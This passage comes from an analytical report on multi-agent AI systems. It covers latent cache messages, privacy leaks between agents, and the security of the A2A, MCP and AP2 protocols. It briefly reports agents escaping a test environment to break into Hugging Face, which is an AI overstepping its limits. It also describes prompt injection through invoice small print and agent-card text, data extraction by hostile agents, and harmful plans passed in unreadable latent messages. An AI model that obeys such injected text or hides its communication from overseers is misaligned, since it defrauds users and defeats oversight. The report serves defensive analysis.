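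Making text copies also uses up much of the time saved, because generating tokens is the slow step. The insurer could copy only a sample of messages, or store every cache and produce text only after a complaint. At 147 megabytes per thousand tokens, the cache for a 10,000-token claim file would take up almost 1.5 gigabytes.

### Tools that interpret internal states

Researchers can examine an agent's internal states without asking it to describe them. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property in a model's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder breaks those numbers down into features, ideally ones that a person can recognise. In Wenzel's experiments, a probe told concepts apart with 99.4% accuracy using a sparse autoencoder's features, compared with 80.4% using text.

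Researchers can analyse latent messages, but recognising a concept from a known set is much easier than reading an unexpected message. The insurer could train a probe to detect that a cache concerned a bank account, but the probe might not recover the account number. It also would not detect an instruction that nobody had thought to look for. The latent tokens in *HyLaT* clustered by subject, so a reviewer might be able to see that a message was about medicine but not what it disclosed about a patient.

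Swapping caches, as Cheng and colleagues did, could also help investigators find the cause of a fraudulent payment without translating the cache. The insurer could replace the claims agent's cache with one made from a clean copy of the invoice and run the payment agent again. If the payment then went to the right account, the small print in the original invoice was probably the cause. This test requires a stored cache and the same version of the model.

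Someone could also alter a cache on its way between agents, and no reader would notice a changed number. *KVMARK* proposes a fragile watermark, a hidden mark that breaks if anyone modifies the cache. An intact mark is evidence that the cache arrived unchanged, but the original could still contain a malicious instruction.

### When readable messages are worth the cost

The forum post *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?* argues that a harmful plan could pass from agent to agent in latent messages and grow worse along the way. It also predicts that leading AI companies will almost certainly adopt the technique if the gains are as large as the LatentMAS paper claims. The post reports no experiments. Results from Cheng and colleagues make the transfer between agents plausible, since caches carried private facts and wrong caches misled the receiver, but their tests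 did not cover harmful plans or long chains of agents. The prediction about adoption is less convincing because the accuracy gains over text are small. Lower cost and higher speed are better reasons for a company to switch.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives high priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Its test for a message between agents is whether the people the agents work for would approve of the message if they fully understood it. This rules out messages meant to evade oversight, but it cannot make a cache understandable. In a system like LatentMAS, the developer chooses the channel rather than the model, so a readability rule has to apply to the system's design as well as the model's conduct.

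Such a rule doesn't need to cover every exchange. Latent messages do little harm between agents solving a mathematics problem whose answer ordinary software can check. The case for text is much stronger before a payment, a disclosure or a change in permissions, when someone may later need to find out which agent introduced an error. Text also lets automatic monitors check the message, and fixed fields can limit what it carries. For the rule to work, the receiving agent must get only the text. If the payment agent also receives the cache, the reviewer is again reading only part of the exchange.

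The insurer would lose little by following this rule. Its payment agent needs a name, an amount and a verified account number, which fit easily into 80 tokens. In Fu and colleagues' test, replacing a message of that length with a cache saved a little over a second.

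## Sensitive data in exchanges between agents

The payment agent in the wrist claim needs only a name, an amount and an account number. Without a clerk, it may also receive the discharge letter, which lists an antidepressant. This can happen without anyone attacking the system. Even if the money goes to the right account, the claimant would have reason to object, because details of his health have reached systems that don't need them.

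### Where the discharge letter ends up

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) identifies seven channels through which a group of agents can expose data. In one plausible version of the claim, information about the antidepressant passes through six of them.

| Channel | How the antidepressant gets there | Where a copy remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The claims agent opens the letter | The claims file |
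| Tool input | The claims agent sends the letter to a translation service | The translation company's records |
| Message between agents | The claims agent attaches the letter to its payment request | The payment agent's message history |
| Shared memory | The claims agent saves a summary of the case | A store that agents handling other claims can read |
| Log | The harness records every message and the model's reasoning | The log store, which engineers can search |
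| Created file | An agent writes a report on the claim | A document folder and its backups |
| Final output | It doesn't: the claimant reads only that the insurer has approved his claim | Nowhere |

If the claimant asked the insurer to delete the letter and the insurer removed only the original, five copies would remain, one of them at another company.

### Judging a transfer by its context

Some of these transfers are legitimate, since the claims agent has to read the letter to check the injury. The letter is equally sensitive in proper and improper transfers, so its sensitivity cannot distinguish them. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes a test called contextual integrity, under which a transfer respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting the information came from, including norms about who may pass it to whom. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists the five features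 that describe a transfer: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the data is about), the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which it moves).

The claimant's agent can properly send the discharge letter to the insurer's claims agent. The sender acts for the patient, who is also the subject of the letter, and the recipient assesses claims. The letter contains medical information, supplied on the terms that the insurer will use it to assess this claim. If the claims agent then attaches the letter to a payment request, the subject and type of information stay the same, but the new recipient has no role in judging injuries. The transfer also breaks the terms on which the claimant supplied the letter.

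A critical article, *the danger of contextual integrity*, describes contextual integrity as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science, although US state privacy laws still mostly rely on giving people notice and a choice. The theory's weakness in practice is that people disagree about norms. The claimant may think the insurer should see only the pages about his wrist, while the insurer may want his full history to check for earlier conditions. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) asked people to review the labels in a privacy test for workplace agents. The reviewers agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a task required an item and 80.6% of the labels on who could see it. Some of the "leaks" in any such test are therefore open to dispute.

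An improper transfer can happen when an agent volunteers too much, a counterpart coaxes data out of it, someone combines pieces of data that look harmless alone, or stored messages or credentials leak.

### Oversharing by a well-meaning agent

*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 936 office tasks that they could complete without disclosing anything private. In one, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate, and an agent running on GPT-6 Astra passed the candidate's background-check record to the hiring manager. Each agent worked alone with applications such as email and calendars, so the study covers what agents disclose but not how they communicate with each other.

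In a single run, the share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's harness. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks in one harness and 45.0% in another, so the software around the model also affects the rate. These rates do not describe ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to invite oversharing, kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, and tested the agents on privacy rules without giving them those rules.

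The agents were better at protecting data that always looks sensitive. On average they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Whether a booking is private depends on who receives it, which an agent can't tell from the format of the data.

When Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code ran each task five times instead of once, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. It would have reached 86% if every run of every task had carried the same independent risk. The agent therefore leaked on many of the same tasks each time. A company could find many of these tasks by testing, but one clean run would not show that a task is safe.

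Longer conversations increase the risk of leaks. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Loose Lips*, paired cooperative agents that each held their own user's personal details, and found up to three times as much leakage over six turns as over one. Absolute rates were low, and in the six-turn conversations agents fully disclosed an average of 0.8% of private items for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.7% for a small Qwen3 model, the lowest and highest rates among the models tested. *Got a Secret?* (2026) reports that seeing peers disclose information makes an agent more likely to do the same.

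Sharma and colleagues tested seven open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found that the models that shared more of the information a task required also shared more unnecessary information. They conclude that leakage is structurally tied to ability. Results from Guo and colleagues are evidence against extending this conclusion to the strongest models. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 97.1% and 99.0% of their tasks, but one leaked about a third as often as the other.

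### What a check of the final answer misses

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent sent a patient's complete medical record to a verification agent, then returned an appointment confirmation that contained no sensitive data. Anyone who reviewed only the confirmation would have approved it.

To measure how often agents share private data unnecessarily, researchers wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In each, one agent coordinated and another carried out the work. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private fields, of which the task required three. A run counted as a leak if any unneeded field appeared in the channel between the agents, whether copied exactly or reworded. Five models produced 4,979 valid runs.

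| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages between agents | Clean output but a leak inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All runs | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

Shared memory leaked sensitive data in 46.7% of runs. Checking only the output would have missed leaks in 41.7% of all runs, or about 60% of the runs that leaked anywhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as a share of violations, but it is a share of all runs, including those with no leak. In healthcare, 62.4% of all runs gave a clean answer but leaked data inside the system.

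A single agent leaked sensitive data in 43.2% of its final outputs, compared with 27.2% for a coordinator and worker doing the same work. Dividing the work can reduce leaks in the final output while exposing more data overall, because the coordinator passes the full context of the task to the worker, whose answer leaves most of it out. El Yagoubi and colleagues caution that the pair also received more structured instructions, which may account for some of the reduction in final-output leaks.

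Half the scenarios involved no attack, and messages between agents leaked sensitive data in 69.3% of those, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks, so attacks were not the main cause. In a separate test of four agent frameworks without attacks, the rate was 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks in the main test, but their breakdown contradicts this. The choice of scenarios and setup probably explains more of it, so the difference in leak rates between channels is better evidence than any single rate.

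The agents belonged to one organisation, and any unneeded field they shared counted as a leak, even if no outsider ever saw it. El Yagoubi and colleagues treat such sharing as a breach of data minimisation that makes a real disclosure more likely. All five models are now old, but Gupta and colleagues also tested newer ones, such as Kimi K3, and still found that models did not reliably filter out inappropriate content or restrict it to authorised users. Giving each user a separate agent reduced violations, largely because agents then shared less of everything, including information the task required. Adding memory made agents better at leaving out irrelevant details but exposed more data to the wrong colleagues.

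### Extraction through conversation

An agent that wants private data can ask another agent for it. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants that arranged travel, a home purchase or insurance for 12 invented people. Each assistant could read its user's emails, calendar, medical history and financial records. It dealt with a service provider's agent that tried to obtain a particular piece of private data by asking questions that seemed to belong to the task. In the ServiceNow test, by contrast, the ticket contained an instruction to abandon the task.

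In one conversation, the provider's agent recommended climbing and diving trips in Greece, then asked for the traveller's medical insurance number, calling this "standard protocol" for risky activities. In another, the agent asked about recent purchases of outdoor equipment, supposedly for a safety assessment. The assistant gave the dates, prices and shop, although it could have said only that the traveller owned climbing and diving gear. In the privacy attacks that Gomaa and colleagues examined closely, the assistants did not ask for proof that such requirements existed.

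The benchmark contains 611 attempts to extract data. Across all three settings, the attempts succeeded 84.7% of the time with GPT-5, 72.9% with Claude Sonnet 4, 60.4% with o3-mini and 37.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gomaa and colleagues report only the travel results for Claude Haiku 3.5 (32.5%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.2%) and Grok 3 (68.0%).

Attempts to extract health data from Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 96.2% of the time in insurance, compared with 50.0% in property purchases. An assistant has good reason to discuss health with an insurer, which makes an excessive question harder to recognise. In insurance, the model leaked 94.1% of the items it should have shared only in less detail, and 57.7% of those unrelated to insurance.

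Because every provider's agent was hostile, these figures measure how well the attack works, not how often assistants encounter it. They could understate the success of a determined attacker, because in the version of the test that *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) describes, the hostile agent gives up after a few turns if the assistant resists. On the other hand, the assistants had no trusted source for checking a claimed requirement. The claimant's agent would be better able to resist the attack if it could look up which documents his policy requires, or ask him before sending anything else.

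### Inference from harmless pieces

Agents' messages can reveal private information together even when no single message does. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) presents tests in which each agent holds one harmless part of a sensitive fact. For example, a pharmacy's agent might disclose that patient 4471 received an antidepressant, without giving a name, and an insurer's agent might confirm that number 4471 belongs to a particular claimant. Anyone who asks both agents learns that this claimant received an antidepressant.

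The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) calls this composition and identifies it as the leak that step-by-step controls address least. A filter that examines each message separately would pass both answers. Contextual integrity is also harder to apply, because its norms attach to types of information, and a fragment may not have an obvious type. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses this problem with bare GPS coordinates, which seem meaningless until someone links them to a place. Using a different reference number with each organisation makes it harder for outsiders to join the records.

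### The Moltbook exposure

Data can also leak from storage after the agents have finished with it. In early 2026, Moltbook, the social network for agents, left its database publicly accessible. Security researcher Jameson O'Reilly and the security company Wiz found the problem independently. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site's public code contained a database key. This is normal with the database service Moltbook used, as long as the owner sets rules on which records each visitor can read. Moltbook had not set these rules, so the key gave full access.

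Moltbook's database held access tokens for 1.5 million registered agents, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. An attacker with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. Visitors could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have planted malicious instructions for the thousands of agents that read posts on the site. Wiz contacted Moltbook on 31 January, and the last fix came just over three hours later. Wiz's account does not establish whether anyone else had copied the data.

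An ordinary failure of access control exposed the database; no agent disclosed it. The same failure would have exposed messages between people. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote all of the site's code, so an AI system may well have left out the access rules, but that would be a programming mistake rather than a failure in how agents communicate.

Some conversations contained unencrypted OpenAI keys, so the fault at Moltbook also exposed OpenAI accounts. Wiz attributes these messages to agents in one passage and to users in another. Moltbook had no way to verify that an "agent" was an AI system, and about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million agents. The case is therefore strong evidence that storing secrets in messages is dangerous, but it offers little evidence of what agents disclose on their own.

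### Sending and storing less

Data minimisation means giving each agent only the data its task requires. Instructing models to do this helps, but not enough. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) found unneeded private data in 81% to 88% of tool calls by three older models, and in 36% to 76% after explicit privacy instructions. Models are also poor at identifying how little data they need. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) searched for the least revealing version of each prompt that still produced a good answer. GPT-5 could still answer well with 85.7% of the private details removed, but when models predicted the minimum themselves, they tended to make details vaguer that they could have removed.

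These results support using software outside the model. Li and Xu's program intercepts each tool call and removes, generalises, replaces or shortens private data before it is sent. With an additional model to judge free text, it cut unneeded data by 85.1% to 95.6%. For payments, the insurer could use a simpler safeguard and accept only requests with three fixed fields, so that the claims agent could not attach the letter. This is a basic form of information-flow control.

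Redaction, which removes sensitive passages from text, has to cover agents' messages and memory as well as their final output. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, a filter on the final output reduced leaks there from 48% to 1% but left the rate of internal leaks at 31%. When they redacted messages and memory in 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. Removing too much could also hurt the wrist claim, because the discharge letter may contain the admission date that shows what 03/04 means.

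Redaction has to account for meaning as well as exact words and formats. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' detection test, searching for planted markers and standard formats, such as card numbers, caught only 18% of the leaks. A filter that deletes the name of an antidepressant could still miss a sentence about a claimant's treatment for depression.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from stolen keys. If the OpenAI keys in Moltbook's messages had expired after an hour, only the most recent would still have worked. It is safer to have the harness add keys when it calls a tool, so that the model never sees them and cannot put them in messages. Neither measure protects the discharge letter, and the claimant cannot replace his medical history the way a company can replace a key.

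Deletion matters more for medical data, and it has to include every copy. Agent memory is especially hard to clear because an agent may have mentioned the antidepressant in a summary with no link to the letter. If the harness attached the claim number to each memory entry, the insurer could find these summaries later. The insurer's contract could also require the translation company to delete its copy, but the insurer would have to trust the company to do so.

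Logs need their own access rules. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, El Yagoubi and colleagues found unneeded private data in logs more often than in tool inputs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 85% for logs and 74% for tool inputs, because the logs included reasoning about data that the model then decided not to send. Contextual integrity also applies to the people who read logs. An engineer investigating a slow payment needs times and error codes, so the insurer could hide message contents by default and record who opens them and why.

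### Data-protection duties

The law already requires some of these measures. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to minimise personal data and to build protection into their systems. The US health privacy law HIPAA has a "minimum necessary" standard, and Quebec's Law 25 also requires minimisation. El Yagoubi and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading, an organisation could break these rules by sharing too much data between its own agents, even if no outsider sees it. They add that this is not legal guidance and that the legal status of messages between agents is unsettled. The GDPR's duties to tell people how their data is used could also apply when agents pass it to other organisations. Rules on automated decisions are separate, since an insurer could decide a claim lawfully and still send the letter to the wrong agent.

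### Keeping an audit trail without keeping every letter

Minimising data conflicts with the need to keep records. An investigator needs the messages to find out which agent misread a date or introduced a false account number, but a complete log is another copy of everybody's medical details. El Yagoubi and colleagues recommend logging every channel before launch and limiting how long the logs are kept.

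The longer an organization keeps messages, the more data a breach can expose. If an insurer handles 10,000 claims a month and keeps full messages for seven years, a single breach could expose 840,000 claims. Keeping them for only three months would reduce that number to 30,000.

The insurer could reduce the conflict by keeping two kinds of record. A long-term record would list which agent sent what type of document to which recipient, when, and under which claim number. It could include a hash of each message, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if they change. Anyone who later produced a copy of the letter could then prove that the claims agent sent it, even after the insurer had deleted the text. The calculation should include a secret key, because otherwise someone could hash every possible date or account number and look for a match. The insurer would keep the full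 messages in a separate encrypted store and delete them after a short, fixed period.

After that deadline, the long-term record would still show that the letter went to the payment agent, but not why the claims agent chose 4 March. The insurer could keep the full messages longer for rejected or disputed claims, when claimants are most likely to need them, and delete the rest on schedule. Those deletions would make it harder to reconstruct a fraud discovered after a year.

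## Communication protocols and what they verify

A record of which agent sent the discharge letter is useful only if the insurer can verify that the named agent sent it. Communication protocols handle this check and several related ones. A protocol is a shared set of rules for how programs find each other, format messages and respond. Agent protocols are older than language models, and an objection from the 1990s helps explain what current ones can and cannot check.

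### Agent languages of the 1990s

In the early 1990s, a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A KQML message had an outer layer that named the sender's act, such as telling or asking, and an inner layer that held the content. In 1997, a standards group called the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) published a similar language, FIPA-ACL.

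Researchers defined these acts by what the sender believed and intended. Under FIPA-ACL, an agent may only "inform" another that a claim is true if it believes the claim and does not think the other agent already has a view on it.

Munindar Singh objected in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998) that nobody outside an agent can check whether it follows a rule to say only what it believes. An insurer that receives a false statement from another company's agent cannot look inside the program to find out whether the agent believed it. The message would look the same whether it was a lie, which breaks the rule, or an honest mistake, which does not. Singh proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. If an agent promises payment within five days, anyone with the message and the bank record can check whether the payment arrived on time.

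Today's protocols mostly leave out agents' beliefs. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "opaque execution" as a guiding principle, which means that agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tools. Its rules cover what an outsider can observe, such as message formats and task status. This meets Singh's objection, but an agent can follow every rule and still send a false statement.

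### Following the claim through A2A

Google introduced A2A in April 2025. In the wrist claim, the claimant's agent first has to find the insurer's agent, and A2A lets it do so through a file at a fixed path on the insurer's website. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), points out that A2A has no standard registry of agents. An agent that doesn't know the right website has to rely on somebody's catalogue. The web address on the claimant's policy would be a safer source.

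The file is called an agent card. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, it must include the agent's name, description and version, the addresses where it accepts requests, the features and formats it supports, and its skills. Access requirements and signatures are optional. A skill such as "assess travel claim" is only a name, a description and some tags, so the claimant's agent has to judge from the wording whether it has found the right agent for a broken wrist.

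A forged card could send the medical file to a stranger. Ghumare describes two attacks that Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the card's description contains instructions aimed at the model that reads it.

A signature protects against the first attack. The insurer's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key that only the insurer holds. The claimant's agent puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed a single character of the address, the check fails. But a fraudster can sign a forged card with his own key, and that signature will be valid too. The claimant's agent therefore has to confirm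 that the key belongs to the insurer, and decide separately whether to trust the insurer.

Next, the claimant's agent has to identify itself. It may need an access token, a credential from an authorisation server that determines what its holder may do. Somebody normally has to register the agent with another company before it can get a token there. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that develops identity software for agents, describes a draft internet standard that would remove this step. The agent would identify itself with a web address where it publishes its details and public keys.

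The claimant's agent can now send the claim. The insurer's agent could answer a simple question directly, but for a claim it would create a task with an ID and a status. The insurer's agent must check on every request that the caller has access to the task, so knowing the ID is not enough to read it. It should also give the same reply for a forbidden task as for one that doesn't exist. Otherwise, outsiders could find out which claims exist by trying different IDs.

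Each A2A message consists of parts that hold text, a file, a link or structured data. The protocol does not require the structured form, even for a date. If the claims agent notices that 03/04 is ambiguous, it can pause the task and ask the claimant's agent for more information.

A task ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and then accepts no more messages. Its output, in this case the decision letter, is called an artifact. The insurer's agent sets the "completed" status, and A2A does not check it against bank records, so the claimant's agent could see a task marked completed before the money arrives, or even if it never does.

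### How MCP differs

The insurer's claims agent would use A2A to communicate with the claimant's agent and MCP, the Model Context Protocol, to open the claims file. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. An MCP server lists its tools with descriptions, and the agent picks one and sends the details that tool needs. With A2A, one agent gives another a task, and the second agent decides how to do it.

An MCP request names the tool, so the insurer can use ordinary software to permit "read claim file" and block "delete claim file". An A2A message has no field for the skill the sender wants, as AGNTCY points out, so the recipient has to infer it from the content. Software between the two agents can check who is asking, but it can't check the request against a list of permitted actions because the message doesn't specify an exact action.

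AGNTCY suggests an extension that would let the sender declare the operation it wants. The declaration could only reduce the sender's permissions. If it could add permissions, an agent could gain access just by claiming to have it.

All three of the main protocols in this area changed in 2026:

| Protocol | What it connects | Current version | Governing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Agents with other agents | 1.0.1 (May 2026) | Agentic AI Foundation |
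| MCP | Agents with tools and data | 2026-07-28 | Agentic AI Foundation |
| AP2 | Agents with merchants and payment services | 0.2 (April 2026) | FIDO Alliance |

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol joined the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, according to the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The Agentic AI Foundation counts more than 150 organisations that back A2A, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it.

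New versions do not reach everyone at once. Version 1.0 of A2A broke compatibility with software written for earlier versions, and Ghumare notes that the JavaScript library took four months to catch up. The latest MCP version also breaks with its predecessors, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*. An insurer may therefore have the newest protections while the hospital's agent still lacks them.

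### Five separate questions

People often call a message "secure" or "trusted" without saying what somebody has checked. For an agent about to act on a message, there are at least five different questions:

| Question | What can answer it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | A certificate, signature or token linked to a known identity | Whether that sender deserves trust |
| Was it altered? | Encryption on a single connection, or a signature across several | Changes made before the sender signed or encrypted it |
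| Is the sender allowed to ask? | An access token, checked against the recipient's rules | Whether this particular request makes sense |
| Did the principal authorise this action? | A signed approval that names the action | Whether the principal knew the relevant facts |
| Is the content true and harmless? | None of these | Everything that depends on the outside world |

Encryption protects a message only while it travels from one system to the next. When the claims agent passes an account number to the payment agent, it opens a new connection, and encryption cannot show whether the number changed between the earlier connection and the new one. A signature stays with the content, so the payment agent could check it no matter how many agents had handled the message. A2A standardises signatures for agent cards, but its ordinary messages have no signature field.

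Many access tokens, like those exposed at Moltbook, work for anyone who has them, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. A stricter kind also requires the holder to prove it has a particular private key.

The doctored invoice could pass the first four checks. The claims agent is genuine, nobody alters its message on the way, its token permits payment requests, and a manager may have approved the payment. The money still goes to the wrong account because each check compares a message with a key or a request with permissions, and none compares the account number with the hospital's real one.

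Signatures can still help indirectly. If the hospital signed its invoices, the fraudster could not add small print to one without invalidating the signature. The insurer would know that the hospital had issued the account number, but would still depend on the hospital to get the number right. A criminal with access to the hospital's billing system could also produce a false invoice with a valid signature.

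Permissions also stay the same when an agent becomes less reliable. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, calls this a mismatch between trust and authorisation. An agent with permission to read email might summarise meeting notes or look for password-reset links, depending on what it has just read. Shi and colleagues prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will try to exceed its permissions. A payment system can still refuse a forbidden payment without having predicted that the agent would attempt it.

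They propose adjusting permissions as an agent works, using the ratio

safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) ÷ risk of the action

An action with a high margin would go ahead, one with a medium margin would go to a person for approval, and one with a low margin would be blocked. If the claims agent had just read an invoice from an unknown sender, trust in its information would fall and a payment might need approval. Trust is hard to measure, because a claims agent that has accepted a false account number may look just as reliable as one with the right number.

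### Passing permissions down a chain

Delegation makes authorisation harder, because the agent that acts may be several steps away from the person whose authority it uses. At each step, an agent should pass on only what the next one needs:

permissions passed on = permissions held ∩ permissions needed for the subtask

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. Suppose a manager lets the claims agent read claims files and approve travel claims of up to €5,000. For the wrist claim, the claims agent might let a translation service read one letter and let the payment agent pay €612 to one account within the next hour. Neither the translation service nor the payment agent could pass on more permission than it had received.

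Narrowing each permission does not limit total payments. The claims agent could create ten permissions for €5,000 each, all within the manager's limit, that together would allow €50,000 of payments. The insurer also needs a running total that covers every branch of the chain.

A2A lets an agent request permission it lacks. If a payment exceeds the payment agent's limit, the agent can pause its task with the status "authorisation required". The claims agent can then pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a manager. The pause does not count as approval. Ghumare recommends sending any credentials outside the chain, because every agent that forwards a credential can read it.

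By design, the A2A specification does not define which actions the manager's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. It does prohibit agents from assuming that approval for one step covers later messages in the same task. Two companies that want to honour each other's approvals therefore have to agree on these terms themselves or adopt an extension.

AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent always has, from authority that exists only for one task. Its software can already enforce rules on standing authority, such as requiring approval whenever a particular agent uses a particular tool. AGNTCY has only sketched a design for task-based permissions and does not yet issue them. Each permission would list the person who approved the action, every agent in the chain, the task, the permitted action, what the action applies to and an expiry time.

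AGNTCY cites the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to argue for task-based authority. Narrower credentials might have limited what those agents could reach. But the agents first escaped their test environment through an unknown software flaw, and permissions do little against an attacker who can bypass the software that checks them. AGNTCY also develops identity tools for agents, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

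Even the narrowest permission does not protect the insurer if the account number in it comes from the doctored invoice. The insurer has to take the number from a source independent of the invoice, such as a register of verified hospital accounts.

### Signed mandates in AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to address the fourth question, whether the principal authorised the action. Google developed it for purchases and donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. A FIDO working group will develop it further, alongside a contribution from Mastercard, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard contribute agentic commerce standards to FIDO Alliance*.

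AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed statements of what someone has authorised. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) describes three: an intent mandate for what the user wants, a cart mandate for a specific purchase and a payment mandate for the payment. Together they form a chain that an investigator can check later.

Suppose the claimant had used an agent to buy his travel insurance, and had signed an intent mandate for a policy that started by 15 March and cost no more than €80. If the agent found one for €64, the cart mandate would record that policy, its price and the seller, and the payment mandate would authorise €64 for that purchase. If the seller then tried to charge €90, the payment service could see that the amount differed from the cart price and exceeded the claimant's limit.

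How much this proves depends on when the person signs. If the claimant reviews the cart and signs it, he has approved that exact policy. Version 0.2 of AP2 also supports "Human Not Present" payments, which the FIDO Alliance describes as purchases that agents make independently on pre-authorised instructions. There, he has approved only a set of conditions. The signatures could prove that the agent kept to the €80 limit, but not that he would have chosen a policy that excludes skiing. To rule out such a policy, he would have needed to think of skiing beforehand and include it in the conditions.

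A mandate must also work only once. A signature cannot ensure this, because a copy of a valid mandate has an equally valid signature, so the payment software has to record when a mandate is used. Louck tested what happens if two copies of a program check a payment at almost the same moment, before either has recorded it. The system paid twice in 30% of trials when the gap between checking and recording was 0.1 milliseconds, in 57% when the gap was 2 milliseconds, and in 100% when the requests were exactly synchronised. A single copy of the program never paid twice. The usual remedy is to combine the check and the record into one step that nothing can interrupt.

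The insurer could use a similar mandate for its own payments. A manager would sign "€612 to this account for claim 4471", and the payment system would reject any other amount or account. This would stop a compromised payment agent from changing the details, but it would not catch a false account number already in the request when the manager signed it.

### What security researchers have found

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, compared four protocols: A2A, MCP, Agora and ANP. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message formats, and ANP is designed for an open network of agents with decentralised identities. The researchers, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, identified twelve weaknesses and rated each with a method based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency:

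risk = likelihood × impact

The risk score is impact multiplied by likelihood, each rated from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A score of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. The likelihood rating takes into account whether a protocol makes the relevant protection mandatory, makes it optional or lacks it. A weakness with an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 2 scores 6, which is a high risk. If a mandatory check lowered the likelihood to 1, the score would fall to 3, which is medium.

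Anbiaee and colleagues criticise A2A for using access tokens that have no strict expiry time and often grant more access than a job requires. They found that agents using MCP choose servers and tools by name and description, so a malicious tool can attract requests by imitating a trusted one. They also measured how often an agent connected to several MCP servers runs a tool from the wrong provider. They consider setup the most important stage for security, because that is when a system decides which identities to trust.

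They also describe the "rug pull", in which a tool or agent behaves well until others depend on it and then turns malicious. Checking identity does not help, because the sender is the same as before.

The ratings are expert judgements based on the protocols' designs, because there are few public deployments in which to measure real attacks. They help identify missing protections, but they can't show how often criminals exploit those gaps. They also go out of date quickly because A2A and MCP change so fast.

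Louck and colleagues (2025) compared A2A, ACP and Coral in an earlier study. They tested software for ACP and Coral but relied on published work for A2A, so the results do not rank the three fairly. Coral had a sound overall design but failed to check identity and permissions properly at one of its entry points. ACP left message signatures optional, which exposed messages to tampering. Coral's developers have since fixed at least one of the flaws.

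Louck's 2026 study covers three platforms on which agents buy and sell: Coral, Fetch.ai's uAgents and AP2. It lists 33 vulnerabilities, of which 11 are in Coral, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2 version 0.2.0. One of the 33 is a combination of three others. Louck sorted the remaining 32 by their main cause:

| Main cause | Number |
|---|---|
| The system checks identity but not permissions | 13 |
| It checks and records a payment or other change in separate steps | 9 |
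| It exposes credentials in places such as logs | 4 |
| It accepts marketplace listings without checking their integrity | 3 |
| It takes the payment destination from an untrusted source | 3 |

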